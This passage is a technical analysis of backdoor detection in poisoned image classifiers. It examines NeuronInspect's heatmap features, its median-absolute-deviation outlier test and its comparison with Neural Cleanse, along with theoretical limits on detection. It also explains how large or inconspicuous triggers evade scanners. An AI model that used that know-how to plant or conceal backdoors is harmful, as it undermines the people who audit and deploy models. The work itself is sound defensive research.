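Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, looked for the trace more directly. They used the classifier's gradient to change each clean photograph step by step until the classifier misclassified it. With an ordinary network, such changes mostly look like noise, so the researchers first smoothed the classifier by adding random noise to many copies of the image, cleaning the copies with a separate denoising network, and combining the classifier's answers.

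In one experiment, the classifier distinguished pandas from airplanes, and a trigger of 30 by 30 pixels made it answer "airplane". The altered panda images developed dense patches of colour, mostly in the trigger's colours, which were much rarer with a clean classifier. Without smoothing, the altered images still contained vague traces of the trigger. Adding noise without the denoiser produced no obvious pattern, so smoothing alone doesn't guarantee a visible trace in a real network, although it did in the toy model.

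To check that the patches were meaningful, Sun and colleagues cut them out or copied their colours to make new triggers. On the panda classifier, the best of these succeeded on 98.8% of images, compared with 91.6% for the attacker's own trigger. On a BadNets classifier with five classes, the figures were 89.2% and 72.6%. The same procedure caused few errors in clean classifiers. The backdoor had evidently made the network respond to a family of patches, which makes it more likely that something in a clean image will partly activate the backdoor.

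They also asked 15 people with basic knowledge of machine learning to judge 50 TrojAI classifiers, after seeing ten examples with the answers. Each participant used one of three methods.

| What the participants used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Altered images from the smoothed classifier | 89% |
| Altered images from the original classifier | 68% |
| Heatmaps of clean images | 52% |

The heatmaps came from RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the model's confidence changes. An accuracy of 52% is about what guessing would give if half the classifiers were backdoored. That fits the toy model, where hiding a pixel reveals the trigger only if the replacement resembles it. But the comparison is not quite fair to the heatmap group, because only the other two groups could paste suspicious patches onto images and see whether the classifier's answer changed. With five people in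 each group, the exact percentages are also unreliable. And people judging heatmaps by eye may miss a difference that a program would find by measuring the maps of all classes.

The method has trouble with inconspicuous triggers. When the trigger was black and white, as pandas are, no clear patch of colour appeared. Larger changes to the images still yielded working triggers, with success rates of 83.0% and 88.6%, compared with 75.8% for the original trigger, but finding them required an experienced observer. Sun and colleagues left out triggers that warp or filter the whole image.

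### Class maps tied to no single image

*Rethinking Interpretation* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) states that heatmaps of individual images cannot identify a backdoor, because nobody knows whether the trigger is in the image. This is right when the backdoor's path is completely off, but too strong when the path is partly active. The paper instead proposes a map for a class as a whole.

The algorithm builds one pattern ν that pushes many different images towards the chosen class. It starts with a black pattern and repeats these steps 650 times:

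1. Draw 128 sample images, subtract the current pattern from each, and clip the results to valid pixel values.
2. Compute the gradient of the classification loss for the chosen class on each image, and average over the 128. Features peculiar to one image tend to cancel out.
3. Combine this average with those of earlier steps, as the Adam training method does, to get an update v.
4. Try the update in both directions, and keep the one that makes the model favour the chosen class more on the sample images.
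5. If the pattern's overall size exceeds a limit η, shrink it to that size: ν ← ν · min(1, η/‖ν‖).

The limit, set at 30, prevents a few extreme pixels from producing the whole effect and encourages coherent shapes. A refinement stage of 150 steps then removes noise by penalising the parts of the pattern that do not activate the network's convolutional layers, while keeping the pattern effective. The whole cycle runs twice.

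For ordinary models, the maps contain recognisable features of the class. Akhtar and Jalwana trained three backdoored VGG-16 networks on ImageNet photographs, each with a different visible trigger and a randomly chosen target class. In all three, the target class's map contained visible traces of the trigger. For example, one model classified pictures containing a Nike sign as "castle", and its castle maps contained traces of the sign.

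This method works where a gradient heatmap fails, because the pattern moves the images far from where they started. Once the pattern is strong enough to activate the trigger's path on some images, their gradients begin to reinforce the pattern. The method is therefore closer to trigger inversion than to a heatmap of a clean image. It shows that the trigger can be recovered from the weights and clean images, but provides little evidence about whether the trigger leaves a trace on an ordinary heatmap.

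Akhtar and Jalwana also test only three models, and they show pictures rather than report a detection rate. Someone who knows that the trigger is a Nike sign will find it more easily in a blurry map than an auditor who doesn't. Akhtar and Jalwana say that their study covers only visible triggers, and a person might not recognise the trace of an invisible one.

Computing one map takes about 19 minutes for VGG-16 and 14 for ResNet-50 on a high-end graphics card. At 19 minutes each, maps for 43 road-sign classes would take nearly 14 hours, and maps for all 1,000 ImageNet classes about 13 days. An auditor might accept that for a single important model. She would also need more clean images than the few dozen a gradient heatmap requires, or have to reuse the same images in every batch.

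### What theory rules out

These experiments concern known attacks, most of which use visible patches. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work against all attackers without assumptions about them, except when the data can take very few values. They stress that detection can still succeed in specific settings. A heatmap test relies on the implicit assumptions that the backdoor runs along a strong path to one class and that clean images partly activate it.

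Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask which kinds of model can be defended at all. They set up a game for functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
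4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function, much as an auditor sees the weights, but she is also given a particular input and must judge whether it is the trigger. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because undetectable backdoors exist when the defender has only the model to judge.

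The trigger x* has to be random, because an attacker who knew it in advance could win trivially. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. The attacker could start with the function that outputs 1 on x* and hand over one that outputs 1 on a different input. The attacker would in effect have removed a backdoor instead of planting one, and the defender would see an ordinary function and an ordinary input, with nothing in the function to reveal the change. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so in this respect the game is easier for the defender than practice is.

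If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best probability of winning that she can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

Here VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. Θ means that the formula holds up to a constant factor. If the dimension is a million, the guarantee is useful only against backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a million. If the class is flexible enough, an attacker with a more widespread backdoor can prevent the defender from doing better than guessing.

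The defender's winning strategy is to predict what the function would output on the suspect input without the backdoor. She collects about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the function's outputs and bases her prediction on them. A sample this small probably contains no input that the backdoor affects. She repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the function's actual output.

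In general this takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class from examples. The converse is false, at least in a theoretical setting where every program can consult the same random function, because some classes there are easy to defend but hard to learn. They also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing for Boolean circuits of reasonable size, which can represent any practical program.

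This negative result also applies to heatmap tests of such circuits. A defender in the game may ignore the suspect input and examine only the function, so any fast test of the model alone is a permitted strategy and must also fail. The positive results don't carry over to heatmap tests, because their strategies need the suspect input. However, the negative result concerns a deliberately obfuscated program, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce one like it. They find it more plausible that a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense.

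Their defence for decision trees comes closest to inspecting a model's internals. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a million reaches any given leaf 20 tests deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve such a deep leaf, so the defender checks how deep the suspect input goes. This takes no longer than running the tree once. Without a suspect input, the check is much less useful, because a tree without a backdoor can have deep leaves too.

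Christiano and colleagues hope that similar defences for other models can use the fact that a backdoor's mechanism is active on the trigger but inactive on most random inputs. This fact is a problem for gradient heatmaps, because an inactive mechanism leaves no mark on the heatmap of a clean image.

A backdoor also doesn't need a part that is usually inactive. Christiano and colleagues give an example with n yes-or-no inputs. The original formula answers 1 when the last two inputs are both 1. The backdoored formula gives the same answer except when the last input is 0 and all the others are 1. With 20 inputs, that is one case in about a million. Written in the obvious way, the backdoored formula has a part that is active only when the first 19 inputs are all 1, which happens for one random set of inputs in 524,288. But the formula can be rearranged so that every elementary step receives each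 possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time. A search for rarely active parts would then find none, although the backdoor is unchanged. It is still an open question whether a fast defence exists for formulas of this general kind.

There are stronger impossibility results for tests that examine only the model. Some backdoors are undetectable under cryptographic assumptions, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes some that no test can detect, whatever its computing power. A model's maker can also shape its explanations while leaving its predictions nearly unchanged, as the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) documents.

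How much of this applies depends on how the attacker plants the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned training data. For the attack to work, ordinary training must learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn the same rule by running the same training, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

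Kaneko tested this on four language models, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs and two kinds of secret rule. When the rule depended on a single position in the sequence, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on all 16 positions in a scrambled way, both accuracies were about 50%, which is chance.

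This removes the cryptographic barrier for a large family of attacks, including BadNets-style poisoning if the attacker does nothing else. It helps an auditor with only clean images less, because the defender in Kaneko's argument needs labelled examples of the trigger and reconstructs the rule of a known backdoor rather than finding out whether one exists. The buyer in the BadNets scenario also receives finished weights from someone who controlled the whole training process, so she cannot assume that the attacker changed only the labels.

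## NeuronInspect step by step

NeuronInspect, which Huang and colleagues designed for a buyer with only the weights and a few clean images, has five steps:

1. Replace the final softmax with a linear output, so that the network returns logits.
2. For each clean image and each class, backpropagate the class's logit to the pixels, discarding negative gradients.
3. Reduce each class's heatmaps to three numbers, which measure how much of the map is bright, how rough it is, and how much it changes from image to image.
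4. Add the three numbers, using fixed weights, to get one score per class.
5. Flag any class whose score is far below the median of all classes.

Huang and colleagues don't specify the number of images, the brightness threshold for the comparison between images, or how to scale the heatmaps. Some of these choices determine whether the method can work at all.

### Clipping negative gradients

Huang and colleagues write that they discard negative gradients by clipping during backpropagation, which suggests that they do more than set the negative values in a finished heatmap to zero. They call the result "rectified saliency". *What is Saliency?*, the guide to a visualisation library called keras-vis, uses the same term for a technique that clips at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels, and credits the idea to Zeiler and Fergus.

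The two readings differ in how they treat a ReLU that was off for the image. Backpropagation sends a signal from the logit back through the network. The ordinary gradient lets the signal through a ReLU only if the unit was on. As Simonyan and colleagues point out, Zeiler and Fergus's rule passes positive signals and blocks negative ones, whether or not the unit was on. The keras-vis guide also describes "guided" saliency, which requires both an active unit and a positive signal.

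In the toy model z = x_1 + 5·ReLU(x_4 − 0.5), pixel 4 is the trigger and has the value 0.1 on a clean image, so the ReLU is off. The signal that reaches it from the logit is 5.

| Rule | The ReLU passes the signal if | Value at pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient, clipped at the end or not | the unit is on | 0 |
| Rectified | the signal is positive | 5 |
| Guided | both | 0 |

The rectified rule therefore reveals a dormant trigger that the ordinary gradient misses, without added noise or smoothing. This may be the best argument for the clipping, though Huang and colleagues justify it only by saying that areas that raise the logit deserve more attention.

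The rule has drawbacks. It opens every harmless path that was off, as noise does. It also blocks some paths that raise the logit. For example, a trigger may work by silencing a unit that would otherwise lower the target's logit. The signal arriving at that unit is negative, so the rule stops it, and no signal reaches the trigger's pixels through this path.

If the backward pass ignores which ReLUs were on, the comparison between images is also affected. The image can then influence the heatmap only through other parts of the network, mainly the max-pooling layers, which send the signal back to whichever of several neighbouring cells was largest. In a network made only of convolutions and ReLUs, the rectified map of a class would be the same for every image, so all classes would be equally persistent and the third feature would be useless. It is also less clear what one can learn about the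 trained model from such a map.

Because clipping at every layer removes part of each signal, an auditor also can no longer centre the logits by subtracting the average map at the end. She must subtract the mean logit first and backpropagate the difference.

### Why the scale of the map matters

Yumi, a blogger who reproduced keras-vis's ordinary heatmaps by hand, shows that the library combines the colour channels as Simonyan and colleagues did, then rescales each map to run from 0 to 1:

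M ← (M − min M) / (max M − min M)

Huang and colleagues may well have used this library, since they share its term for the clipping and their reason for removing the softmax closely matches the explanation in Yumi's post. However, they do not mention rescaling, and without it the first feature could indicate the opposite of what it should.

Suppose an ordinary class has six pixels with a gradient of 1 and zeros elsewhere. The target class also has six such pixels, plus four trigger pixels with a gradient of 5. The gradients sum to 6 for the ordinary class and 26 for the target. NeuronInspect flags unusually small values, so it would miss the target. After rescaling, the target's trigger pixels become 1 and its other six become 0.2, for a sum of 5.2, which is below the ordinary class's 6.

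Rescaling thus makes the target's map look compact, because the bright trigger dims everything else. It also removes the steepness of the trigger's path, the main reason to expect a trace, and leaves only the shape of the map.

### Computing the three features

The next table shows 4×4-pixel heatmaps for two clean images, A and B. Every pixel is 0 or 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The target class has the same heatmap on both images, with a bright block in the corner where the trigger would go.

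| Ordinary class, image A | Ordinary class, image B | Target class, both images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

The first feature is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all pixels:

f_sparse(M) = Σ_ij |M_ij|

It is 6 for the ordinary class on both images and 4 for the target.

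Huang and colleagues expect the target's heatmap to highlight only the trigger's location, and they look for the smallest L1 norm. Confusingly, they write that this heatmap should be "least sparse", which would normally mean that it is spread over many pixels. By "sparseness" they evidently mean the norm itself. On their poster for the same work, they describe the target's map as "sparse, centralized and unique", which agrees with the formula if "sparse" has its usual meaning.

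The second feature measures roughness. It applies a Laplacian filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours, and sums the absolute results:

f_smooth(M) = Σ_ij |(M ⊛ L)_ij|

Here ⊛ is convolution and L is the filter. The most common form of the filter adds the pixels above, below, left and right of each pixel and subtracts four times the pixel itself. Pixels outside the image count as 0.

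In the target's map, each bright pixel has two bright neighbours, so the filter gives 2 − 4 = −2, and the four bright pixels contribute 8. Four dark pixels touch the block and contribute 1 each, for a total of 12. In the ordinary maps, no two bright pixels are neighbours, so the filter gives −4 at each, and the six bright pixels contribute 24. The dark pixels add 1 for every bright neighbour, which is 16 on image A and 18 on image B. The totals are 40 and 42, with an average of 41.

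Roughness adds information to the L1 norm. If the target's four bright pixels were in the four corners of the image instead of one block, the L1 norm would still be 4, but the roughness would double to 24. Together, the two measures are a sensible way to look for a sticker, but they are less suited to a faint overlay across the whole image, whose map could be broad and uneven.

The third feature, persistence, compares maps of the same class on different images. A function T sets each pixel to 1 if it exceeds a threshold and to 0 otherwise. The XOR operation, written ⊕, gives 1 where two maps differ and 0 where they agree. For images A and B, the ordinary class has three pixels that are bright only on A and three only on B, so the count of differing pixels is 6. The target's maps are identical, so its count is 0.

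### The trouble with a chain of XORs

With more than two images, Huang and colleagues' formula joins all the maps in one chain:

f_persistent = ‖T(M_1) ⊕ T(M_2) ⊕ … ⊕ T(M_k)‖₁

A chain of XORs gives 1 at a pixel when that pixel is bright in an odd number of maps, so it doesn't test whether all the maps agree. A perfectly persistent target class, whose four corner pixels are bright in every map, scores 4 with three images but 0 with two or four.

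Three different maps can also score 0. Suppose the only bright pixels are a and b in the first map, b and c in the second, and a and c in the third. Each of these pixels is bright in exactly two maps, so the chain gives 0 everywhere.

The literal formula can still separate some classes. Suppose each pixel of an ordinary class is bright with probability q, independently for each image. The probability that it is bright in an odd number of k images is

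(1 − (1 − 2q)^k) / 2

With q at 0.1 and ten images, the probability that a pixel counts is 0.45, so about 457 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 by 32 map would count. A fixed patch of 16 pixels would score far lower, at 0 or 16. Adding images makes the measure worse, because maps that hardly change start to look the same as maps that change a lot. With 100 images, the probability is 0.49 for a pixel that is bright 2% of the time and 0.50 for one that is bright 20% of the time.

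Comparing the maps in pairs avoids these problems:

P = 2 / (k(k − 1)) · Σ_{a<b} ‖T(M_a) ⊕ T(M_b)‖₁

This is the average number of pixels that differ between two maps. Identical maps score 0, however many there are, and the three maps with pixels a, b and c score 2. In the 100-image example, the rarely bright pixel differs between two maps with probability 0.04, and the other pixel with probability 0.32. Huang and colleagues probably meant something like this, because they describe XOR as a way to measure the similarity between heatmaps, and the alternatives they tried, mean squared error and a structural similarity index, both compare two images at a time.

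Even the pairwise count tends to give lower scores to maps with few bright pixels. A class with a single bright pixel that moves to a new place on every image scores 2, below the ordinary class's 6, though no part of its map persists. Dividing the count by the number of pixels that are bright in either map would correct this. The class with the moving pixel would then score 1, the ordinary class 6/9 (about 0.67), and the target class 0. Pang and colleagues used the same ratio to compare sets of active neurons.

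All three of Huang and colleagues' features are zero for a blank heatmap, which would make it the most suspicious map possible. A harmless class could have a blank heatmap if the clipping removed all its gradients, so an auditor should check for blank maps before looking for outliers.

### Weighting the features

The score of a class is a weighted sum:

f = λ_sp · f_sparse + λ_sm · f_smooth + λ_pe · f_persistent

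Huang and colleagues used weights of 0.1, 1 and 1 for MNIST and 1, 1 and 10 for GTSRB, a set of German road signs. Applied to the small maps, they give:

| | Ordinary class | Target class |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 6 | 4 |
| Roughness | 41 | 12 |
| Persistence | 6 | 0 |
| Score with MNIST weights | 47.6 | 12.4 |
| Score with GTSRB weights | 107 | 16 |

The target class has the lower score with both sets of weights. Roughness accounts for 29 of the 35.2 points between the two classes with the MNIST weights, while persistence accounts for 60 of the 91 points with the GTSRB weights.

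NeuronInspect combines the features to reduce false alarms. In a test on one backdoored road-sign model, persistence alone flagged the target and two clean classes, and neither of the other features flagged anything, but the combined score flagged only the target. The two features that fail separately can still help because their errors partly cancel. If a class lies 1.7 standard deviations below average on each of three features, and the features vary independently and have equal weight, then it lies 1.7 × √3, or 2.9, standard deviations below average on their sum. In practice the gain is smaller, because a map with few bright pixels also tends to have low roughness and a low pairwise count.

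Huang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the weights, so an auditor with a new kind of image has no rule for setting them. TrojanVision's *model_inspection*, part of the TrojanZoo platform, uses very different default weights: 0.00001 for each of the first two features and 1 for persistence. If the maps run from 0 to 1, a 32 by 32 map has an L1 norm of at most 1,024 and a roughness of at most 4,096. Together these add at most about 0.05 to the score, while a single pixel that differs between two images adds 1, so the first two features can do little more than break ties in persistence. On the small maps, the scores would be 6.0005 and 0.0002.

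The right weights depend on the size and scale of the maps, so neither set is wrong in itself. But two auditors who use different weights could both report running NeuronInspect while measuring different things. Dividing each feature by its typical spread across the classes before adding them would at least put the three features on a comparable scale, and it requires no models with known backdoors.

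### Finding the outlying class

Huang and colleagues' outlier test starts from the median score m. It then takes the distance of every class from the median, and the median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The anomaly index of class c is

A_c = |s_c − m| / MAD

where s_c is the class's score. If a class lies below the median and its index exceeds 2, the test flags it as a likely target.

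Suppose a digit classifier's ten scores are 12.4, 41, 43, 45, 47, 48, 50, 52, 54 and 57, and the first belongs to the target class. The median is 47.5. The sorted distances from it are 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 4.5, 4.5, 6.5, 6.5, 9.5 and 35.1, so their median, the MAD, is 4.5. The target's index is 35.1 / 4.5 = 7.8. The class with the next lowest score has an index of 1.4. The class with the highest score has an index of 2.1, but it does not count in the test because its score is above the median.

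The more familiar method measures distance from the mean in standard deviations. Leys, Ley and colleagues (2013), whose *Detecting outliers* Huang and colleagues cite for their test, object that outliers distort both the mean and the standard deviation. In the example, the target pulls the mean down to 44.9 and raises the standard deviation to 12.4, so it lies only 2.6 standard deviations from the mean, and the common cut-off of three would miss it. That cut-off could never flag one of ten classes, because no value in a set of ten can lie more than 9/√10, or 2.85, sample standard deviations from the mean.

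A large outlier hardly affects the median and the MAD. If the target's score were 0 instead of 12.4, both would stay the same. This holds only if most classes are clean, an assumption stated in *Neural Cleanse*, where Wang, Yao and colleagues used the anomaly index before Huang and colleagues did. If an attacker plants a backdoor for every class, there may be no outlier to find.

### A missing constant

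A threshold of 2 suggests two standard deviations, but the MAD is smaller than a standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the middle, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations. Multiplying it by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, converts it. Real Statistics' *Identifying Outliers using MAD* derives the constant in the same way, from the point below which 75% of a standard normal distribution lies. The rescaled index is

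A_c = |s_c − m| / (1.4826 · MAD)

For the target in the example, this reduces the index from 7.8 to 5.3.

Wang and colleagues include the constant. Huang and colleagues leave it out of their definition, but they may have applied it without saying so, since they refer to a "normalized anomaly index" and compare their values directly with those of Neural Cleanse. Without the constant, a threshold of 2 corresponds to only 1.35 standard deviations instead of 2. According to Statistics By Jim, Leys and colleagues recommend a cut-off of 2.5, which Real Statistics converts to 3.71 unscaled MADs.

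The constant 1.4826 is easy to misapply. *Defenses against Poisoning Attacks*, a set of lecture slides by Vakanski (2024), explains the Neural Cleanse test with the values 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. Their median is 3 and their MAD is 2, so 6 has an unscaled index of 1.5 and 9 has an unscaled index of 3. The slides multiply these indices by 1.4826, get 2.2 and 4.4, and treat both values as outliers. The definition requires dividing, which gives 1.0 and 2.0. The test should ignore both values in any case, since they lie above the median and Neural Cleanse looks for unusually small triggers.

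### How often a clean model fails

If a clean class's score is normally distributed, it has a less than 5% chance of lying more than two standard deviations from the middle, and a 2.3% chance of lying that far below it. These probabilities apply to clean classes and don't give the probability that a flagged class has a backdoor. Wang and colleagues reverse this implication when they write that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier.

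It is also a statement about one class, whereas an auditor tests all of them and rejects the model if any class fails. If p is the chance that a clean class fails and the K classes are independent, the chance that a clean model fails is

1 − (1 − p)^K

For ten classes and p = 0.0228, this is 1 − 0.9772^10, or about 21%. For the 43 road signs it is 63%. If the auditor leaves out the constant, p rises to 0.0887 and the figures become 60% and 98%.

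| Classes | Clean classes flagged per model, on average | Clean models flagged | Clean models flagged without the constant | Threshold that flags 5% of clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 21% | 60% | 2.57 |
| 43 | 1.0 | 63% | 98% | 3.04 |
| 1,000 | 23 | nearly all | nearly all | 3.88 |

The last column uses the rescaled index. Without the constant, the thresholds would be 3.81, 4.50 and 5.76 MADs.

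These figures treat the median and the MAD as exact, but both are rough estimates with only ten classes. In some clean models the MAD is too small by chance, which inflates every index, so the real rate for ten independent normal scores would be higher than 21%.

A fixed threshold of 2 is therefore unsuitable for models with many classes. On an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, it would flag about 23 clean classes, and an auditor would have to tell the backdoored class apart from them. Standard outlier tests adjust for the number of data points. NIST, for example, describes one whose critical values depend on it. A higher threshold makes detection harder, but the required threshold grows slowly with the number of classes, from 2.57 standard deviations for ten classes to 3.88 for 1,000.

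Whether NeuronInspect could use the higher threshold and still detect backdoored models depends on the missing constant. Huang and colleagues' road-sign models with patch triggers had indices between 3.04 and 4.03. If the indices are rescaled, the threshold is 3.04 and all of these models would be detected, the lowest-scoring one only barely. If they are not, the threshold is 4.50 and NeuronInspect would miss all of them.

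### Scores that are not normal

Published results differ from this arithmetic, which suggests that real scores are not independent and normal. NeuronInspect itself provides little evidence on this. The highest index in Huang and colleagues' clean road-sign model was 1.34. Even with the constant, if scores were independent and normal, only about 2% of clean 43-class models would have a highest index that low.

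Neural Cleanse provides a stronger example, although it scores classes by the size of their reconstructed triggers rather than by heatmap features. Wang and colleagues tested a face classifier with 1,283 classes, and no class in the clean version had an index above 2. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the chance of this would be about one in seven trillion. In the backdoored version, the test flagged the target and 23 clean classes, fairly close to the 29 that a normal distribution predicts. The shape of the distribution evidently differed between the two models, so a false-alarm rate measured on one model may not hold for another.

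One reason is that the scores cannot be negative. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are also asymmetric, and cite later work showing that the MAD still applies to such distributions. The MAD does still measure spread, but the constant changes. As O'Reilly's *Absolute Deviation Around the Median* explains, 1.4826 is right only for normal data. More importantly, a floor at zero limits how far below the median a class can lie. The largest possible index for a low score is

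m / (1.4826 · MAD)

If the median is 50 and the MAD is 20, the highest anomaly index a low score can reach is 1.7. This is below the threshold of 2, so the test could not flag the target even if its heatmap were blank. With exponentially distributed scores, in which many classes are near zero and a few are very high, the limit is 0.97. The test would never flag such a model, whether or not it had a backdoor. A clean result is therefore weak evidence unless the auditor also checks that an index above 2 was possible.

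The distribution can also be skewed the other way. Most classes might have broad maps while a few have compact, stable ones, for instance because the network recognises one sign by a symbol that is always in the middle of the picture. Even without an attacker, these classes would fall far below the median more often than the normal distribution predicts.

Classes aren't independent either, because they share the network's internal features and the auditor tests them on the same images. If unusually cluttered images raise every class's score by the same amount, the median rises equally, so no index changes and the false-alarm rate stays the same. But similar classes, such as signs for different speed limits, may have similar heatmaps and therefore similar scores. False alarms then tend to come in groups, so fewer clean models fail, but those that do may have several flagged classes.

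Having few classes also causes problems. With two classes, the median lies halfway between the scores, so the MAD equals each score's distance from the median. Both classes therefore have an unscaled index of exactly 1, and the test can never flag either. With three classes, the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring scores. For example, scores of 40, 47 and 50 have a MAD of 3, which gives the lowest class an unscaled index of 7/3, or about 2.3. Without the constant, the test would flag that class, even though the three scores are unremarkable.

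Tied or nearly tied scores can also make the test fail. TrojanVision's default weights make the score almost equal to a count of pixels, so many classes may have nearly the same score. If more than half of the scores are exactly equal, the MAD is 0 and the index is undefined. If they differ only in the fourth decimal place, the MAD is tiny, and a class whose heatmap differs from the others by a single pixel can have an index in the thousands.

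## What the original tests found and what a repetition found

Huang and colleagues compared NeuronInspect with Neural Cleanse, which applies the same kind of outlier test to the sizes of reconstructed triggers.

### Neural Cleanse and large triggers

For each class t, Neural Cleanse searches for a mask m and a pattern Δ that send clean images to that class while covering as little of the image as possible. Wang and colleagues write the search as

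min over m and Δ: ℓ(t, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ · |m|

A stamps the candidate trigger onto a clean image x, using the same formula as the attacker, and f is the classifier. The loss ℓ is small when the classifier outputs t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values. The weight λ sets how strongly larger masks are penalized, and the program adjusts it during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the clean images.

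A class with a backdoor should need a much smaller mask than the others. In the original tests, one road-sign model had a white square of 4×4 pixels in a corner as its trigger, so the true mask had a size of 16. The search found a mask of size 14.7 in the same corner. All six backdoored models had an index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2.

Because the target class stands out only by the size of its mask, a large enough trigger can hide it. On road signs of 32×32 pixels, Wang and colleagues could no longer detect the target class once the trigger, a white square, grew beyond 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for a face classifier with 1,283 people. They explain that clean classes need larger masks when there are more classes, so the target's mask can be larger and still stand out. A large trigger doesn't always hide the target class.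 In a face model whose trigger had a size of 3,481, the search found a working mask of size 311 in a different part of the image.

*Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that Neural Cleanse also produces triggers with high success rates for classes that have no backdoor, both on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet. One of the CIFAR-10 triggers looked like an airplane and made the classifier answer "airplane". A reconstructed trigger that works is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if it is unusually small.

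Two other scanners try to improve on this search. In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) add penalty terms that steer the search away from implausible triggers, and they replace trigger size with a new measure of trigger quality. They report that Neural Cleanse fails almost completely when the trigger's size, shape and position vary. ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) looks for neurons that strongly raise the score of only one class, then searches for a trigger that activates them.

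### NeuronInspect on digits and road signs

Huang and colleagues planted their backdoors by poisoning 1% of the training images. The target class in the digit models was always 5. NeuronInspect computed an index of 3.64 for the digit model with a one-pixel trigger, and between 6.05 and 6.67 for those with square triggers from 2×2 to 4×4. The clean digit model had an index of 1.77.

The target was always class 20 in the road-sign models. Huang and colleagues used two trigger patterns, two corners and five trigger sizes, giving 20 backdoored models, four for each trigger size.

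| Trigger size | NeuronInspect index | Neural Cleanse index | Models in which Neural Cleanse flagged the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 3.04–3.21 | 2.43–2.82 | 4 of 4 |
| 8×8 | 3.75–4.03 | 2.59–2.97 | 4 of 4 |
| 10×10 | 3.79–4.02 | 2.11–2.88 | 4 of 4 |
| 12×12 | 3.67–3.80 | 1.77–2.44 | 1 of 4 |
| 14×14 | 3.54–3.66 | 1.42–1.89 | 0 of 4 |
| Clean model | 1.34 | 1.42 | – |

NeuronInspect flagged only class 20 in all 20 models. Neural Cleanse flagged the target in 13, only clean classes in two, and nothing in five. An auditor using Neural Cleanse would still have rejected the two models in which it flagged only clean classes, though for the wrong reason.

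The large triggers hardly affected NeuronInspect, which makes sense because it doesn't have to rebuild them. But Neural Cleanse did worse here than in tests by its developers, Wang and colleagues. It missed the target in three of the four models with 12×12 triggers, a size that Wang and colleagues could still detect, and its index was below 3 even with 6×6 triggers. Wang and colleagues had poisoned 10% to 20% of the training images, so their networks may have learned the triggers more thoroughly. The table may therefore slightly understate how well Neural Cleanse works.

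Huang and colleagues also tried a translucent trigger that covered the whole image, with a stated transparency of 10%. NeuronInspect flagged the right class with an index of 2.24, while Neural Cleanse missed it with an index of only 1.44. If the trigger supplies a tenth of each pixel, its mask has a size of 0.1 × 1,024, or about 102. Neural Cleanse found a 10×10 patch, which is close to that size, every time, so size alone probably doesn't explain the failure. The penalty on the mask favours solutions with a few strong pixels, and the search may seldom find a faint trigger that covers the whole image.

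NeuronInspect's index of 2.24 is closer to the clean digit model's 1.77 than to the index of any patch, and it would fall below a threshold strict enough for 43 classes. With only one model with a faint trigger, it is hard to know whether NeuronInspect can detect such triggers in general.

The speed advantage is clearer. On the same graphics card, NeuronInspect took 54 seconds for a road-sign model and Neural Cleanse took 557. For the digits, the times were 3.8 and 44 seconds. The difference matters more for classifiers with many classes. Before Wang and colleagues found a shortcut, Neural Cleanse needed over five hours for the face classifier with 1,283 people.

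Two clean models, one for each set of images, are too few to estimate how often NeuronInspect raises a false alarm. Even if half of all clean models failed the test, two chosen at random would both pass a quarter of the time. The clean road-sign model does suggest that class 20 was not an outlier before anyone planted a backdoor. But the 20 backdoored models share a target class and a training set, so they are closer to repetitions of one experiment than to 20 separate tests. They provide little evidence about the other 42 signs. Some of those signs may naturally have broad, changeable heatmaps, which a trigger would have to alter much more to make them outliers.

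### How much depends on the weights

The indices from Huang and colleagues' test of the separate features, on one backdoored road-sign model, show how much the score relies on persistence.

| Score | Anomaly index | Classes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three features combined | 4.03 | 20 |
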